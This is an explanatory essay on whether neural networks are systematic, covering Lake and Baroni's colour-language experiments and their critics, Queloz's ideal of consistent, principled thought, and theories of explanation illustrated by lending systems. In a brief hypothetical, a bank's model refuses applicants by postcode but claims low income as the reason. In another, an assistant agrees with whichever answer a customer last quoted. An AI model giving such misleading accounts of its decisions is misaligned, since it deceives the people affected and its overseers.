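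The network receives 14 study examples, such as the three just given, and a query, but never these rules. "Gazzer" occurs only once in the examples, by itself, as "jump" did in SCAN. One of the queries is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", which a person could work out as follows.

1. The examples show that "kiki" applies last, so the query divides into "gazzer zup fep" and "dax wif".
2. "Gazzer zup fep" is green red green.
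3. "Dax wif" is yellow yellow yellow.
4. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, which gives yellow yellow yellow green red green.

The network trains on 100,000 such sets of examples and queries, after which its weights no longer change. The language above is not among those used in training, so the network can learn what "wif" means only from the 14 examples it is given in the test. The network is an ordinary transformer, the design behind today's language models, but a tiny one with about 1.4 million weights.

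Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people. Their answers exactly followed the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network's did so 82.4% of the time when it sampled from its possible answers. On answers longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%. People and the network made some of the same mistakes, such as giving exactly one colour for every word.

This close match is partly a product of the training. People had been right about 80% of the time, so Lake and Baroni paired a fifth of the training queries with human-like mistakes instead of correct answers. The network's accuracy when it always gave its top choice is better evidence of what it could do. By that measure, the best of ten training runs got everything right, and the average was 92.9%. A transformer of the same design that trained only on the 14 examples, without practice on other languages,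 got nothing right in any of ten runs.

The method also works on parts of the older tests. Its error rate was 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test, compared with 99.27% for an ordinary transformer, and 0.87% on the parts of COGS that test new uses of words. But the network trained this way got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on COGS's new sentence structures.

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Smolensky, whom Queloz quotes, called the result a "breakthrough in the ability to train networks to be systematic". *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* provides some independent support. It reports that a network with similar training could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples.

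Lake and Baroni also expected their method to let an ordinary network handle combinations missing from a new language's study examples, but only if the language as a whole resembled the ones the network had practised on. Within that range, the network could learn new rules. The supplement to Lake and Baroni's paper describes 26 rules absent from training, each of which arranges colours in a new pattern of eight, and the best networks applied them correctly over 99% of the time.

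### Small changes to the same language

Goodale and Mascarenhas ran further tests on one of Lake and Baroni's networks, the version trained only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had reported to be perfectly systematic. They kept the study examples, generated 100 random queries in the language above, and ran each query with every possible pairing of words and colours.

The pairing should make no difference, since the choice of word for red is arbitrary. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every pairing, 24 under some pairings but not others, and the remaining 25 under none.

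They then looked closely at one query, which in the words used above would be "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". They write it as "c1 surround ch after ch thrice", where ch is the held-out colour, which the examples show only by itself. The correct answer is green green green yellow green yellow. The network gave the correct pattern for 1,993 of 4,320 pairings, or 46.1%.

Goodale and Mascarenhas report an accuracy of "at most 70%", but that figure includes 1,045 answers in which the network seems to have applied "zup" to everything after it. That reading of the query is defensible, but it isn't the intended one, because "zup" only joins two single colour words in the examples.

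Lake privately suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the study examples might have caused the errors. Shuffling the examples raised the share of correct answers to 64.5%, or 86.1% with the second reading included. But the order shouldn't matter either, so Goodale and Mascarenhas count the improvement as another sign of fragility. The results also varied with the held-out colour.

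| Held-out colour | Correct, fixed order (%) | Correct, shuffled order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62.1 | 73.5 |
| Blue | 56.1 | 59.7 |
| Red | 53.8 | 75.8 |
| Purple | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| Pink | 38.5 | 67.4 |
| Yellow | 16.1 | 41.4 |

Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast their query with "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which the network answered correctly in the original test. This comparison shows less than it seems to, because the answer is six greens and a network that muddled the order would still get it right. The query worked through earlier, "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", is a better comparison because it has the same structure with three different colours. If the network was perfect on the original test, it answered that query correctly too. It is hard to think of a misunderstanding of "zup", "kiki" or "wif" that would still give the right answer to that query but the wrong answer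 to the new one.

When yellow is the held-out colour, the network usually answers the new query incorrectly. If someone explained its correct answers elsewhere by saying that it had worked out what the three words mean, a reader would wrongly expect it to answer the new query correctly too.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rule for "wif", replacing "three times" with other numbers. In training, a rule's output was always between two and eight colours long. The network could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, though less accurately as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or just once. When the examples included either of those rules, it even failed to copy an answer given in the examples.

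The failure at nine is not very surprising, since nine colours is longer than any answer in training, and Lake and Baroni had already reported trouble with length. The failure at one is harder to explain, as is the result of a further experiment, in which Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules whose output was four colours long. The network had trained on outputs of three and five colours but could not reliably learn to repeat something four times. Lake and Baroni's 26 new rules were an easier test, because training had included plenty of other rules of the same length.

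Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also found problems of this kind. They reran one of the trained networks on 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking it. The network got 41%, 52% and 54% of the queries right on the three worst languages, and on the worst it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". Lake and Baroni report an average of about 95% on this set. Woydt and colleagues also found that 179 of the 200 languages were less new than they seemed, because their combinations of rules had already occurred in training if one ignores which word has which meaning.

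Nobody has given people the new queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit this, though they strongly suspect that people would do better, and they think it was up to Lake and Baroni to check. People got about a fifth of the original queries wrong, so a few errors wouldn't disqualify a network. The kind of error matters more. Woydt and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow from a wrong assumption applied consistently, from glitches, which don't follow from any particular assumption. Someone who thinks every word stands for one colour will make many mistakes, but that assumption explains them all and predicts the next one. No such assumption explains why a network does worse when the held-out colour is yellow.

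### Working in steps

All of these networks had to answer immediately. Woydt and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness of the method, because the network cannot check a guess about "wif" against the examples before answering. Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and there is some evidence that this makes a large difference to recombination.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a test much like the one with "jump". The models learned operations such as reversing, rotating or removing duplicates. In training, one operation appeared only by itself. Models that had learned to write out each step could still use it with high accuracy in sequences of nine operations. Models that had to answer directly did poorly, whichever operation the researchers had shown only by itself.

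Writing out the steps probably helps because it makes a new problem more familiar. A chain of nine operations may be unlike anything in training, but each line of the written solution applies one familiar operation to one list. The whole procedure can therefore recombine parts correctly without the network being any more systematic within a single step.

Lake and Baroni gave their colour task to GPT-4 in 2023. It got 58% right with the examples sorted from short to long, and 14% with the same examples in random order. They limited its output to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for all ten queries together, or 32 for a single query. These limits left little room for working through the problems, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current reasoning model would do.

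Researchers still use SCAN and COGS. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses both to compare two ways of training language models. But the tests may be too easy in one respect. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) point out in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that a SCAN command already specifies what to do and in what order. Much of the difficulty in real problems is finding the right sequence of actions, especially when one action can undo or obscure the effect of another.

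In Qi and colleagues' own test, TranSGrid, a network receives two six-by-six boards of digits and must produce a series of moves that turns the first into the second. The moves shift rows or columns and rotate small blocks. The researchers trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million examples. The largest solved 79.6% of an ordinary test. It solved 55.3% of the TranSGrid problems, in which moves often mask each other's effects, and 15.8% of the hardest third. Problem length explained only part of this gap, which remained for problems no longer than those in training. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers either limited how much the moves could interfere with one another or gave the network every move except the last.

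Larger networks scored much higher. The smallest, with about 1 million weights, solved 16.1% of the TranSGrid problems. Even the largest had only 88 million weights, which is very small by current standards, so these scores are better evidence of what SCAN leaves out than of what networks cannot do.

### Two verdicts on the challenge

Queloz cites Lake and Baroni's result as part of the main evidence that the systematicity challenge has lost much of its force, while Goodale and Mascarenhas cite their own experiments as evidence that it is unmet. They disagree less than this suggests, because both sides hold that good test scores could not settle the matter. Queloz thinks Fodor's theoretical arguments need separate answers, and Goodale and Mascarenhas think even flawless behaviour would need an explanation, as with the list of four sentences.

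The new experiments weaken Queloz's evidence about behaviour. The network that was supposed to have met the challenge gave wrong answers to many simple queries in its own test language. But Goodale and Mascarenhas also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that current networks of generic design do not behave systematically. They tested one training method on very small networks with a vocabulary of eight words, and the only large language model they mention is GPT-4. The results with written steps suggest that a network can recombine parts much more reliably one step at a time than all at once.

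Lake and Baroni suggest that the abilities occur together because of practice. They admit that no child learns from 100,000 artificial grammars, but suggest that children may get better at combining words because they have reasons to do it and do it often. In their networks, practice accounts for the gaps as well as the abilities. The network that trained on outputs of two to eight colours could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, and the one that never practised on fours had trouble with four. A grammar with a rule for repetition would not predict that pattern.

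So an explanation of what such a network does should mention what it was trained on. "It has learned to repeat the colour as often as the examples show" is a good summary of its behaviour for small numbers, but it is wrong for a single repetition.

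## The wider demand for consistent, connected and principled thought

Tests such as SCAN mark each answer separately, so they would not reveal whether a network contradicts itself from one conversation to the next.

Queloz thinks that failures of this kind now matter more to people who use AI systems. A language model will explain almost any answer if asked, but the explanation may conflict with the facts or with the model's other answers, or have no real bearing on the answer it is meant to support. It may also appeal to a principle invented for the occasion, which Queloz calls the "If you don't like my principles, I have others" problem. In all these cases the model explains itself, and it may also meet Fodor's standard, but it lacks macrosystematicity, which is order across a whole body of thoughts.

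Queloz's central claim is that when users ask for explainable AI, they are asking for one part of a wider ideal of consistent, connected and principled thought. Euclid's geometry was an early model for this ideal, and Christian Wolff, Immanuel Kant and Johann Heinrich Lambert developed theories of it in the eighteenth century. Queloz thinks the long argument about John and Mary has kept AI researchers from noticing it.

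### Six statements about refunds

Queloz divides macrosystematicity into five dimensions. Other philosophers have listed nine or eleven, but he thinks most of the extra ones either apply only to particular fields or fall under his five.

To see how they work, suppose that an online shop's AI assistant tells various customers the following:

1. You can return anything within 30 days for a full refund.
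2. You can't return headphones once you have opened the box.
3. We will refund a kettle that breaks within a year, because kitchen goods should last.
4. We will refund a lamp that breaks within a year, because electrical goods should last.
5. We will refund a tent that breaks within a year, because outdoor goods should last.
6. Refunds reach your account within five days.

| Dimension | What it requires | Score | Why |
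|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No contradictions | Poor | Someone who opened a pair of headphones yesterday both can and can't return them |
| Coherence | Statements that support one another | Poor | No statement is a reason for any other |
| Comprehensiveness | No gaps in what the statements are meant to cover | Fair | Nothing covers a novel whose pages fall out after two months |
| Principledness | Particular claims that fall under general principles | Fair | The kettle, lamp and tent have principles behind them, but the headphones don't |
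| Parsimony | As few principles as possible | Poor | Three principles about durable goods do the work of one |

The shop could replace the first five statements with two principles. It will refund anything returned within 30 days that it can sell as new, and anything that breaks in normal use within a year. Opened headphones then get no refund unless they break, which removes the contradiction. The kettle, the lamp, the tent and the novel all get the same answer for the same reason. The rule about five days is still unconnected to the others, but the set has improved on every dimension.

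Now the shop starts selling cheese, gift cards and films to download. Nobody can send a download back, and it is unclear whether mouldy cheese counts as "broken" or what a broken gift card would be. Three more principles would close these gaps, but the shop would then have five instead of two. If it keeps to two, the policy is easy to remember but some customers get no answer. A single principle to refund "whatever deserves a refund" would not solve the problem, because no one could work out from it whether to refund the cheese.

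Queloz expects such conflicts between comprehensiveness and parsimony, and compares them to the trade-off between speed and safety in car design. He thinks the balance should depend on what the system is for, and gives no formula for it. Older theories of coherence have the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes five criteria for coherence that the philosopher Laurence BonJour proposed in 1985, and notes that he said little about how to compare two systems when each does better on a different criterion.

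Nobody can score a policy until someone has put it into words. A shop that gives refunds to polite customers without saying so also has a policy, but it won't appear in the table. Queloz's *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, a 2024 draft of his paper, listed explicitness as a sixth dimension. In the published version, it is a precondition for the other five.

### An ideal that guides thinking

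Queloz argues that macrosystematicity is a regulative ideal, which would have no use if human thought were already systematic. This is a reply to the objection that it is unfair to hold machines to the standard because people, who often contradict themselves, don't meet it.

Kant contrasted regulative principles with constitutive ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason*, his main example of a constitutive idea is causation, since we can experience a world only because we take events to have causes. A regulative principle guides scientists' research without guaranteeing what they will find. They should look for laws that unify as much as possible, as Newton's laws unified Copernicus's hypothesis with Galileo's observations. Nature may not be that unified, and physicists still haven't found a satisfactory way to combine general relativity with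 quantum mechanics. Kant compared the goal to an imaginary focus, which Queloz likens to the vanishing point in a perspective drawing, a point that guides the lines on the paper although it doesn't exist in the room.

To strive towards this ideal, a machine needs only the dispositions to produce outputs that fit together and to correct those that don't. Queloz adds that both dispositions must be robust, and that the system may correct its outputs by itself or after feedback. A language model strives to be grammatical in the same sense.

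Suppose a customer points out that the shop's assistant has given two different answers about headphones. The assistant is striving for consistency if it admits the conflict, settles on one answer and gives the next customer the same one. Agreeing with whichever answer the customer quoted last would not count as striving for consistency, even if most of the assistant's other statements happened to fit together.

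This definition has the advantage that people can test from the outside whether a system meets it. It is also quite permissive, because it doesn't specify how reliable a disposition has to be. An assistant that notices contradictions only when customers complain could still qualify to some extent. An assistant that corrects a contradiction may also keep the false statement and drop the true one. Even so, Queloz thinks today's language models fall short of the definition, and he calls the task of building networks that strive in this sense the "hard systematicity challenge".

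To show that AI should meet the standard at all, he identifies five functions that systematising serves for people and asks whether AI users need them too.

### Having a view at all

The most basic is the *constitutive function*. Queloz takes it from Kant and other Enlightenment writers, and illustrates it with a stick that looks straight in air and bent in water. Someone completely indifferent to the conflict between these appearances would not be treating them as appearances of one stick. Being bothered by contradictions is therefore part of what it is to think about objects. The philosopher Bernard Williams made the related point that if a person's beliefs keep changing when nothing in the world has changed, other people eventually stop regarding them as beliefs, and might call them "propositional moods" instead.

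On this argument, if a language model asserts something, later denies it and shows no tendency to resolve the conflict, users can't treat either sentence as expressing the model's view, and it makes little sense to ask why the model holds that view. Queloz's 2024 draft emphasises robots that combine camera images, spoken instructions and readings from their own joints. If such a robot doesn't treat a mismatch between what it sees and what it has been told as something to fix, it isn't treating the two as information about the same world.

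Whether Kant is the right source for this is debatable. In *Kant on the Theoretical Use of the Ideas of Reason*, Chulanon argues that Kant's ideas of reason only guide experience, and that they make *comprehension* possible, meaning knowledge that involves explanatory understanding. On that reading, Kant would better support a claim about understanding than a claim about having thoughts at all. But Kant also wrote that without reason's search for unity there would be "no coherent use of the understanding", which favours Queloz. Williams's point holds without Kant, but it justifies only a modest demand, since a model can avoid blatant contradictions and still have many gaps and unconnected opinions.

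### Understanding an answer

The *hermeneutic function* of systematising is to make thoughts intelligible. Queloz draws here on Brandom and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that words describe things only because they place them "in a space of implications". For example, someone who understands that Rex is a dog knows that Rex could be a pet and can't be a bird. For Brandom, understanding a claim means knowing which claims support it, follow from it or conflict with it. He rejects the picture of understanding as an "inner lightbulb" that comes on.

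A network used in research might produce a hypothesis without showing how it fits the data or follows from known principles. Scientists might then know exactly what its wording means but still not properly understand the hypothesis. They need to see these connections, and it helps if the network states them. This argument is about the scientists' understanding, so it doesn't depend on whether the network understands anything.

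Mathematicians have made a similar complaint. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in an 88-hour effort by thousands of AI agents (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

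Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until they could appear in a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies will produce answers faster than anyone can do this work, and that a flood of "true/false" statements could harm the subject.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no individual can absorb. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is what matters, but thinks universities had already undermined it by rewarding people for the number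 of papers they publish.

The dispute complicates Queloz's account, though it isn't about explainability as such. A formal proof is about as systematic as anything can be, since every line follows from axioms or earlier lines and a computer can check for mistakes. If mathematicians still don't understand why the theorem holds, then internal order is not enough. The proof has to connect to ideas they already have, in a form short enough to survey. Queloz allows for this when he says that understanding needs parsimony, but it means that whether an answer is well integrated depends partly on the reader. The model also doesn't have to do the integrating itself. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces.

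### Deciding whether to believe it

Nguyen's theorems show that people can have good reason to accept something they don't understand. Queloz therefore separates understanding from the *epistemological function*, in which people decide whether to accept a new claim partly by how well it fits what they already believe.

Kant thought that nothing in the quality of a dream distinguishes it from waking life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his solution with someone who dreams of winning the lottery and wakes up believing it. They find out the truth by checking whether the belief connects with the rest of what they know, such as the numbers on the ticket. Queloz's main modern source is Nicholas Rescher, who described systematising as "quality control" for claims to knowledge. In *The Task of Philosophy* (2019), Rescher also says that philosophy should ensure that our answers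 to some questions "square with" our answers to others.

Each time a language model tells its users something new, they have to decide whether to accept it. Queloz infers that they will want reasons for the model's answers, and will want those reasons to be consistent with one another and fewer than the answers they support.

But Rescher's test concerns how well a claim fits what the user has grounds to believe, not how well it fits the model's other answers. A model that often contradicts itself could still produce one answer that fits the user's beliefs perfectly, and the user would be right to accept it after checking. Consistency among the model's answers matters more when the user can't check and has to rely on the model's general trustworthiness.

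### Criticism, fairness and teaching

Systematising can also expose problems in beliefs that people already hold, which Queloz calls its *critical function*. In ethics, writers such as W. D. Ross and R. M. Hare asked readers to state their principles and follow them through, hoping that prejudices would prove inconsistent with them. An AI model can likewise point out a conflict in a user's opinions, and the user can ask the model for its principles and check whether its answers follow from them.

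The second direction matters most when a model helps decide what happens to people. Judges and hospital ethics committees have to show that their decisions follow from general principles and that they treat like cases alike. Queloz argues that people subject to AI-assisted decisions will want the same assurance, even if developers have removed most of the bias.

This seems to be the most convincing of the five functions, because fairness is a relation between cases. "Your income was too low" can be a true and complete account of why a bank refused one applicant, but she can't learn from it whether the bank lent to someone else with the same income. She can learn that only from a principle, together with evidence of how the bank applied it to others. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee fairness, since a bank that refuses everyone from one district is treating like cases alike by its own standards.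 But once the bank has stated that rule, people can object to it.

Finally, order makes things easier to teach and remember, which Queloz calls the *didactic function*. The ancient Greeks used *systema* for flocks and formations of soldiers. Writers first applied "system" to bodies of doctrine in the sixteenth century, when Protestant theologians published surveys of the new faith because its followers were confused about what to believe. Philosophers soon copied them, with books such as Keckermann's *Systema logicae* of 1600. Psychology supports the method, since people remember new material better when they can group it into a few meaningful chunks.

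This also applies to AI tutors and to any model that people use in place of an encyclopedia. Unlike a textbook, whose structure is fixed, a model can answer follow-up questions and connect a point to what the reader already knows. Queloz adds that orderly presentation makes a message more persuasive. That helps a teacher with a sound lesson, but it also makes falsehoods more persuasive.

### From the functions to explainability

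Put together, the functions give Queloz an argument that explainability is a facet of systematicity. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Users want explanations of AI outputs for certain purposes, such as understanding an answer, deciding whether to accept it or challenging it.
2. An explanation serves these purposes by connecting the answer to other claims through reasons.
3. It serves them well only if it agrees with the model's other explanations and draws on a few general principles.
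4. Consistency, rational connection and economy of principles are dimensions of systematicity.
5. So what users want from an explanation is a degree of systematicity.
6. Users also want systematicity where no explanation is at issue. They want today's answer to agree with yesterday's, for example, even if they haven't asked for the reasons behind either.
7. So the demand for explainability is one part of a wider demand for systematicity.

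The argument covers users, not developers, and Queloz thinks that the degree of systematicity users need varies with the use.

Step 5 is the most doubtful. The earlier steps support the claim that a good explanation must be systematic to some degree, but they don't establish that a systematic explanation gives users everything they wanted from it. The answer could still be false, or the explanation could be wrong about how the model reached it.

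### Whether a good fit is a sign of truth

Nobody checked with the shop while tidying up its refund policy. The shop may actually repair broken goods and never refund them, in which case the two principles would be consistent and economical but wrong.

Philosophers call this the *isolation objection* to coherence theories. How well a set of beliefs fits together depends only on the beliefs, so it can't by itself show that they fit the world. A related objection is that many incompatible systems may be equally coherent. For example, dropping either the general promise about 30 days or the rule about headphones from the original six statements leaves a consistent set of five.

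According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most leading coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. Rescher starts from "truth-candidates", claims that have something in their favour, then finds the largest consistent sets of them and chooses the most plausible set. In the refund case, checking the shop's printed terms would make one set more plausible than the other, but the choice would then depend on the printed terms, because coherence alone couldn't settle it.

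Agreement can still be powerful evidence under the right conditions. Olsson, in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reports an emerging consensus that coherence can't point to the truth unless the sources of information are individually credible and collectively independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two sources, each right 80% of the time, both endorse it. If they are independent, the probability that the claim is true becomes

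$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

If the second source only repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.8. If each source is right only half the time, their agreement leaves the probability at 0.5. Olsson also offers a proof that no measure of coherence can be a reliable guide to truth in general, even when other things are equal.

The independence condition is a problem for anyone who wants to trust a model because its answers agree. The answers all come from the same weights, so ten matching answers are closer to one witness repeating himself than to ten witnesses. Agreement between a model's answer and a laboratory measurement is much better evidence.

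The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen thinks simplicity, unity and explanatory power are reasons to *use* a theory but don't make it more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* gives his examples of false theories that explained a great deal, such as Bohr's theory of the atom. It also describes a 2007 experiment by Tania Lombrozo, in which people chose between one disease and a combination of two as the cause of a patient's symptoms. Most preferred the single disease until they learned that the combination was ten times as common. Users with this preference may accept an AI system's explanation because it is simple, even when a more complicated one is more probable.

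Queloz mentions van Fraassen's caution and agrees that systematicity doesn't guarantee truth. He claims that it helps people decide which statements to admit into a body of beliefs that they also test against evidence. That is reasonable, and it supports asking models for answers that people can connect to things they have checked. It gives much less support to trusting a model's answers because they fit together.

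### Outputs, explanations and machinery

Queloz's five dimensions apply to sets of statements, and his definition of striving refers only to what a system tends to produce and correct. His argument is therefore about outputs, including explanations, and applies whether the system is built from symbols or connection strengths. Goodale and Mascarenhas insist that systematic behaviour doesn't establish what is going on inside a network, but they agree that behaviour is what matters most directly in practical applications.

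For some of the functions, outputs are enough. A student can learn from a clear explanation of photosynthesis and check it against a textbook, whatever process generated it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes a language model's self-explanation as a justification in terms of the subject matter. A sound justification can be an excellent reason to accept the answer even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

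The critical function requires more. Queloz writes that systematising lets people verify that a decision is "indeed based on the right kind of supporting considerations". Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants because of their postcode and then writes that their incomes were too low. If everyone in that postcode has a low income and everyone elsewhere has a high one, the explanations could be consistent, principled and economical, yet all of them would misstate what drove the decisions. Fluency does not prevent this. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that people usually take a good explanation as evidence that the person giving it understands the subject, and questions whether they can make the same inference about language models.

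Looking for systematicity across many decisions can expose a false explanation that seemed fine by itself. If the bank's model refused a rich applicant from the poor district, or accepted a poor one from elsewhere, the stated principle would no longer fit its decisions. But as long as income and postcode go together, comparing past decisions can't show which one the model used, and an applicant who wants to know needs evidence about the model's workings.

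Queloz's argument succeeds for the reasons to accept an output, which have to fit with other reasons and other cases. How the model derived the output is a separate question of fact, and an explanation can be systematic in all five respects and still describe that derivation incorrectly.

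## Whether an explanation needs a rule-governed system

An explanation can be fully consistent with a system's other explanations and still be false. It is less clear whether an explanation can be true of a system whose decisions follow no general rule. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about a closely related question, which is whether explaining an event requires showing how it fits a wider pattern. Some think it does. Others think it is enough to find what caused the event, even if nothing else ever happens in the same way.

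### A lender with 1,024 kinds of applicant

Suppose a lender asks applicants ten yes/no questions, such as whether they have a job or any savings. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, or profiles, and a computer system approves or refuses each of them. The lender might use any of these systems:

- The *threshold system* approves everyone who answers yes at least six times and refuses everyone else.
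- The *random system* looks up each profile in a table. Someone once filled in the table by tossing a coin 1,024 times, and it has not changed since, so the same profile always gets the same decision.
- The *exceptions system* applies the threshold rule but reverses the decision for 40 profiles, which have nothing in common.

An applicant who sees only the decision on her own application can't tell which system made it. If she asks why the lender refused her, the possible answers depend on the system and on what counts as an explanation.

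### Explaining by finding patterns

On the *unificationist* view, to explain is to bring many facts under a few patterns, as Newton's laws did. Friedman (1974) gave an important modern defence of this view in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, arguing that we understand the world better when we reduce the number of "brute" facts, which we have to accept without explanation.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed his own version in 1981 and expanded it in 1989 in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. He counts patterns of argument instead of brute facts. An argument pattern is an argument with blanks in it and instructions for filling them, such as "organisms with two copies of gene variant A develop trait P". The best set of explanations derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. The patterns must also be *stringent*, meaning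 they tightly restrict what can go in the blanks. Otherwise, a single loose pattern could fit any argument. On this view, one can judge an explanation only as part of such a set.

The threshold system suits unificationism well because one pattern yields all 1,024 decisions. Each decision follows from how many times the applicant said yes and the rule of approving anyone who said yes at least six times and refusing everyone else.

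One pattern also covers all the random system's decisions. The table lists a decision for each profile, and the system makes that decision. If we only counted patterns, the random system would be as well explained as the threshold system. Kitcher could object that the lookup pattern isn't stringent, since it would allow any decision for any profile, but he offers no general measure of stringency. Friedman's original idea deals with the case more directly, because the threshold rule leaves one brute fact about how the system decides, while the lookup pattern leaves 1,024.

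So for a unificationist, the random system's decisions have hardly any explanation, while the exceptions system's decisions have a good one, apart from 40 that remain unexplained.

Unificationism has trouble accounting for the role of causes in explanation, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the solar system. An astronomer can use Newton's laws and the planets' present motions to derive where they will be next year. She can also use the same laws and next year's motions to derive where the planets are now. The two derivations are equally unified, but we normally think only the first explains anything, because the future doesn't cause the present.

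### Explaining by finding what made the difference

In 1962 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that we can explain why an inkwell tipped over by saying that someone's knee hit the desk and caused the spill, without mentioning any law. Carl Hempel, who held that scientific explanations need laws, replied that the word "caused" tacitly claims that some regularity connects knocks like this one with spills. Otherwise, he thought, we would only be saying that one thing happened and then another did.

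Wesley Salmon later proposed that we explain an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it, such as the paths of two billiard balls and their collision. The random system's decisions can be explained this way without mentioning any other applicant. The computer received ten answers, found the matching row, read the entry and printed a refusal.

But a trace like this doesn't show which parts of it mattered. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cue stick gives a billiard ball both momentum and a smudge of chalk, and the ball carries both into the collision, but only the momentum explains where the balls go next. Likewise, the applicant's name may pass through the lender's computer along with her ten answers without affecting the decision.

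James Woodward's interventionist account addresses this problem. He requires an explanation to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Formally, an explanation needs a true causal generalisation, the actual values of the causes, and an account of how the result would change if those values changed.

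The random system can meet this standard. To find out what would have changed a refusal, we change one answer at a time and look up the decision for the new profile. Each of the ten changes has an even chance of reversing the decision, so we should expect only about one of the 1,024 profiles to have a decision that no single change would reverse. Under the threshold rule, a single change can reverse the decision only for the 462 profiles with exactly five or six yeses. If an explanation is one change that would have reversed the decision, more applicants can get one from the random system than from the threshold system.

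But those explanations don't carry over to anyone else. The 1,024 profiles form 512 pairs, and the two profiles in each pair differ only in the answer about savings. The effect of having savings in each pair is as follows.

| Effect of having savings | Threshold system | Random system (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a refusal into an approval | 126 pairs | 128 pairs |
| Turns an approval into a refusal | 0 pairs | 128 pairs |
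| Makes no difference | 386 pairs | 256 pairs |

An applicant may be told, correctly, that the random system would have approved her if she had had savings. If she then saves some money and also finds a job, the savings may no longer help and could even be why the system refuses her again.

Woodward calls the missing property *invariance*. A causal generalisation is invariant over the range of changes under which it still holds. Hooke's law describes the force of a spring until the spring is stretched too far, and Newton's law of gravity holds over a much wider range. A generalisation may also hold across different background conditions, as smoking causes lung cancer in people with all sorts of diets. In the random system, the effect of savings holds for one profile and may vanish or reverse when any other answer changes.

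On Woodward's account, then, the generality of an explanation is a matter of degree, and at minimum the system only has to respond to some feature of the case in a repeatable way. The random system does this because its table is fixed. A system that tossed a new coin for every applicant would not, since nothing on the form would affect the result or even its probability. Hempel's regularity is also minimal here, since it says only that whenever this profile goes into this table, the result is a refusal.

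These two approaches may be less opposed than they look. Salmon called Friedman's paper seminal, and he eventually argued for reconciling unification with his own causal model. In the lender's case, an applicant who wants to know what went wrong needs the cause of one decision, while someone deciding whether to apply needs the pattern across decisions.

### How short a complete explanation can be

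A complete description of the random system takes 1,024 bits, one for each yes/no decision in its table. Nearly all such tables have no shorter description.

The proof only requires counting. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. There is one description of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, so the number of descriptions with at most *k* bits is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Each description can pick out at most one table. The share of tables with a description of 1,000 bits or fewer is therefore at most

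$$\frac{2^{1001}-1}{2^{1024}} < \frac{1}{2^{23}} \approx \frac{1}{8{,}400{,}000}$$

So fewer than one table in eight million can be shortened by even 24 bits.

The argument assumes that we choose the language of description before we see the table, since otherwise we could invent a one-letter name for it. Mathematicians usually choose a programming language and call the length of the shortest program that produces something its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Switching to another language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the thing is. But no general method can compute the length, so an analyst who fails to find a rule can't conclude that there isn't one. For example, if the lender had filled in the table with the first 1,024 binary digits of pi, the decisions would look like coin tosses even though one line could describe them all.

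The threshold system's rule also fits on one line. The exceptions system needs that line and a list of the 40 exceptions. Each profile takes ten bits to write down, which makes 400 bits, but the order of the list doesn't matter, and this saves about 160:

$$\log_2 \binom{1024}{40} \approx 240 \text{ bits}$$

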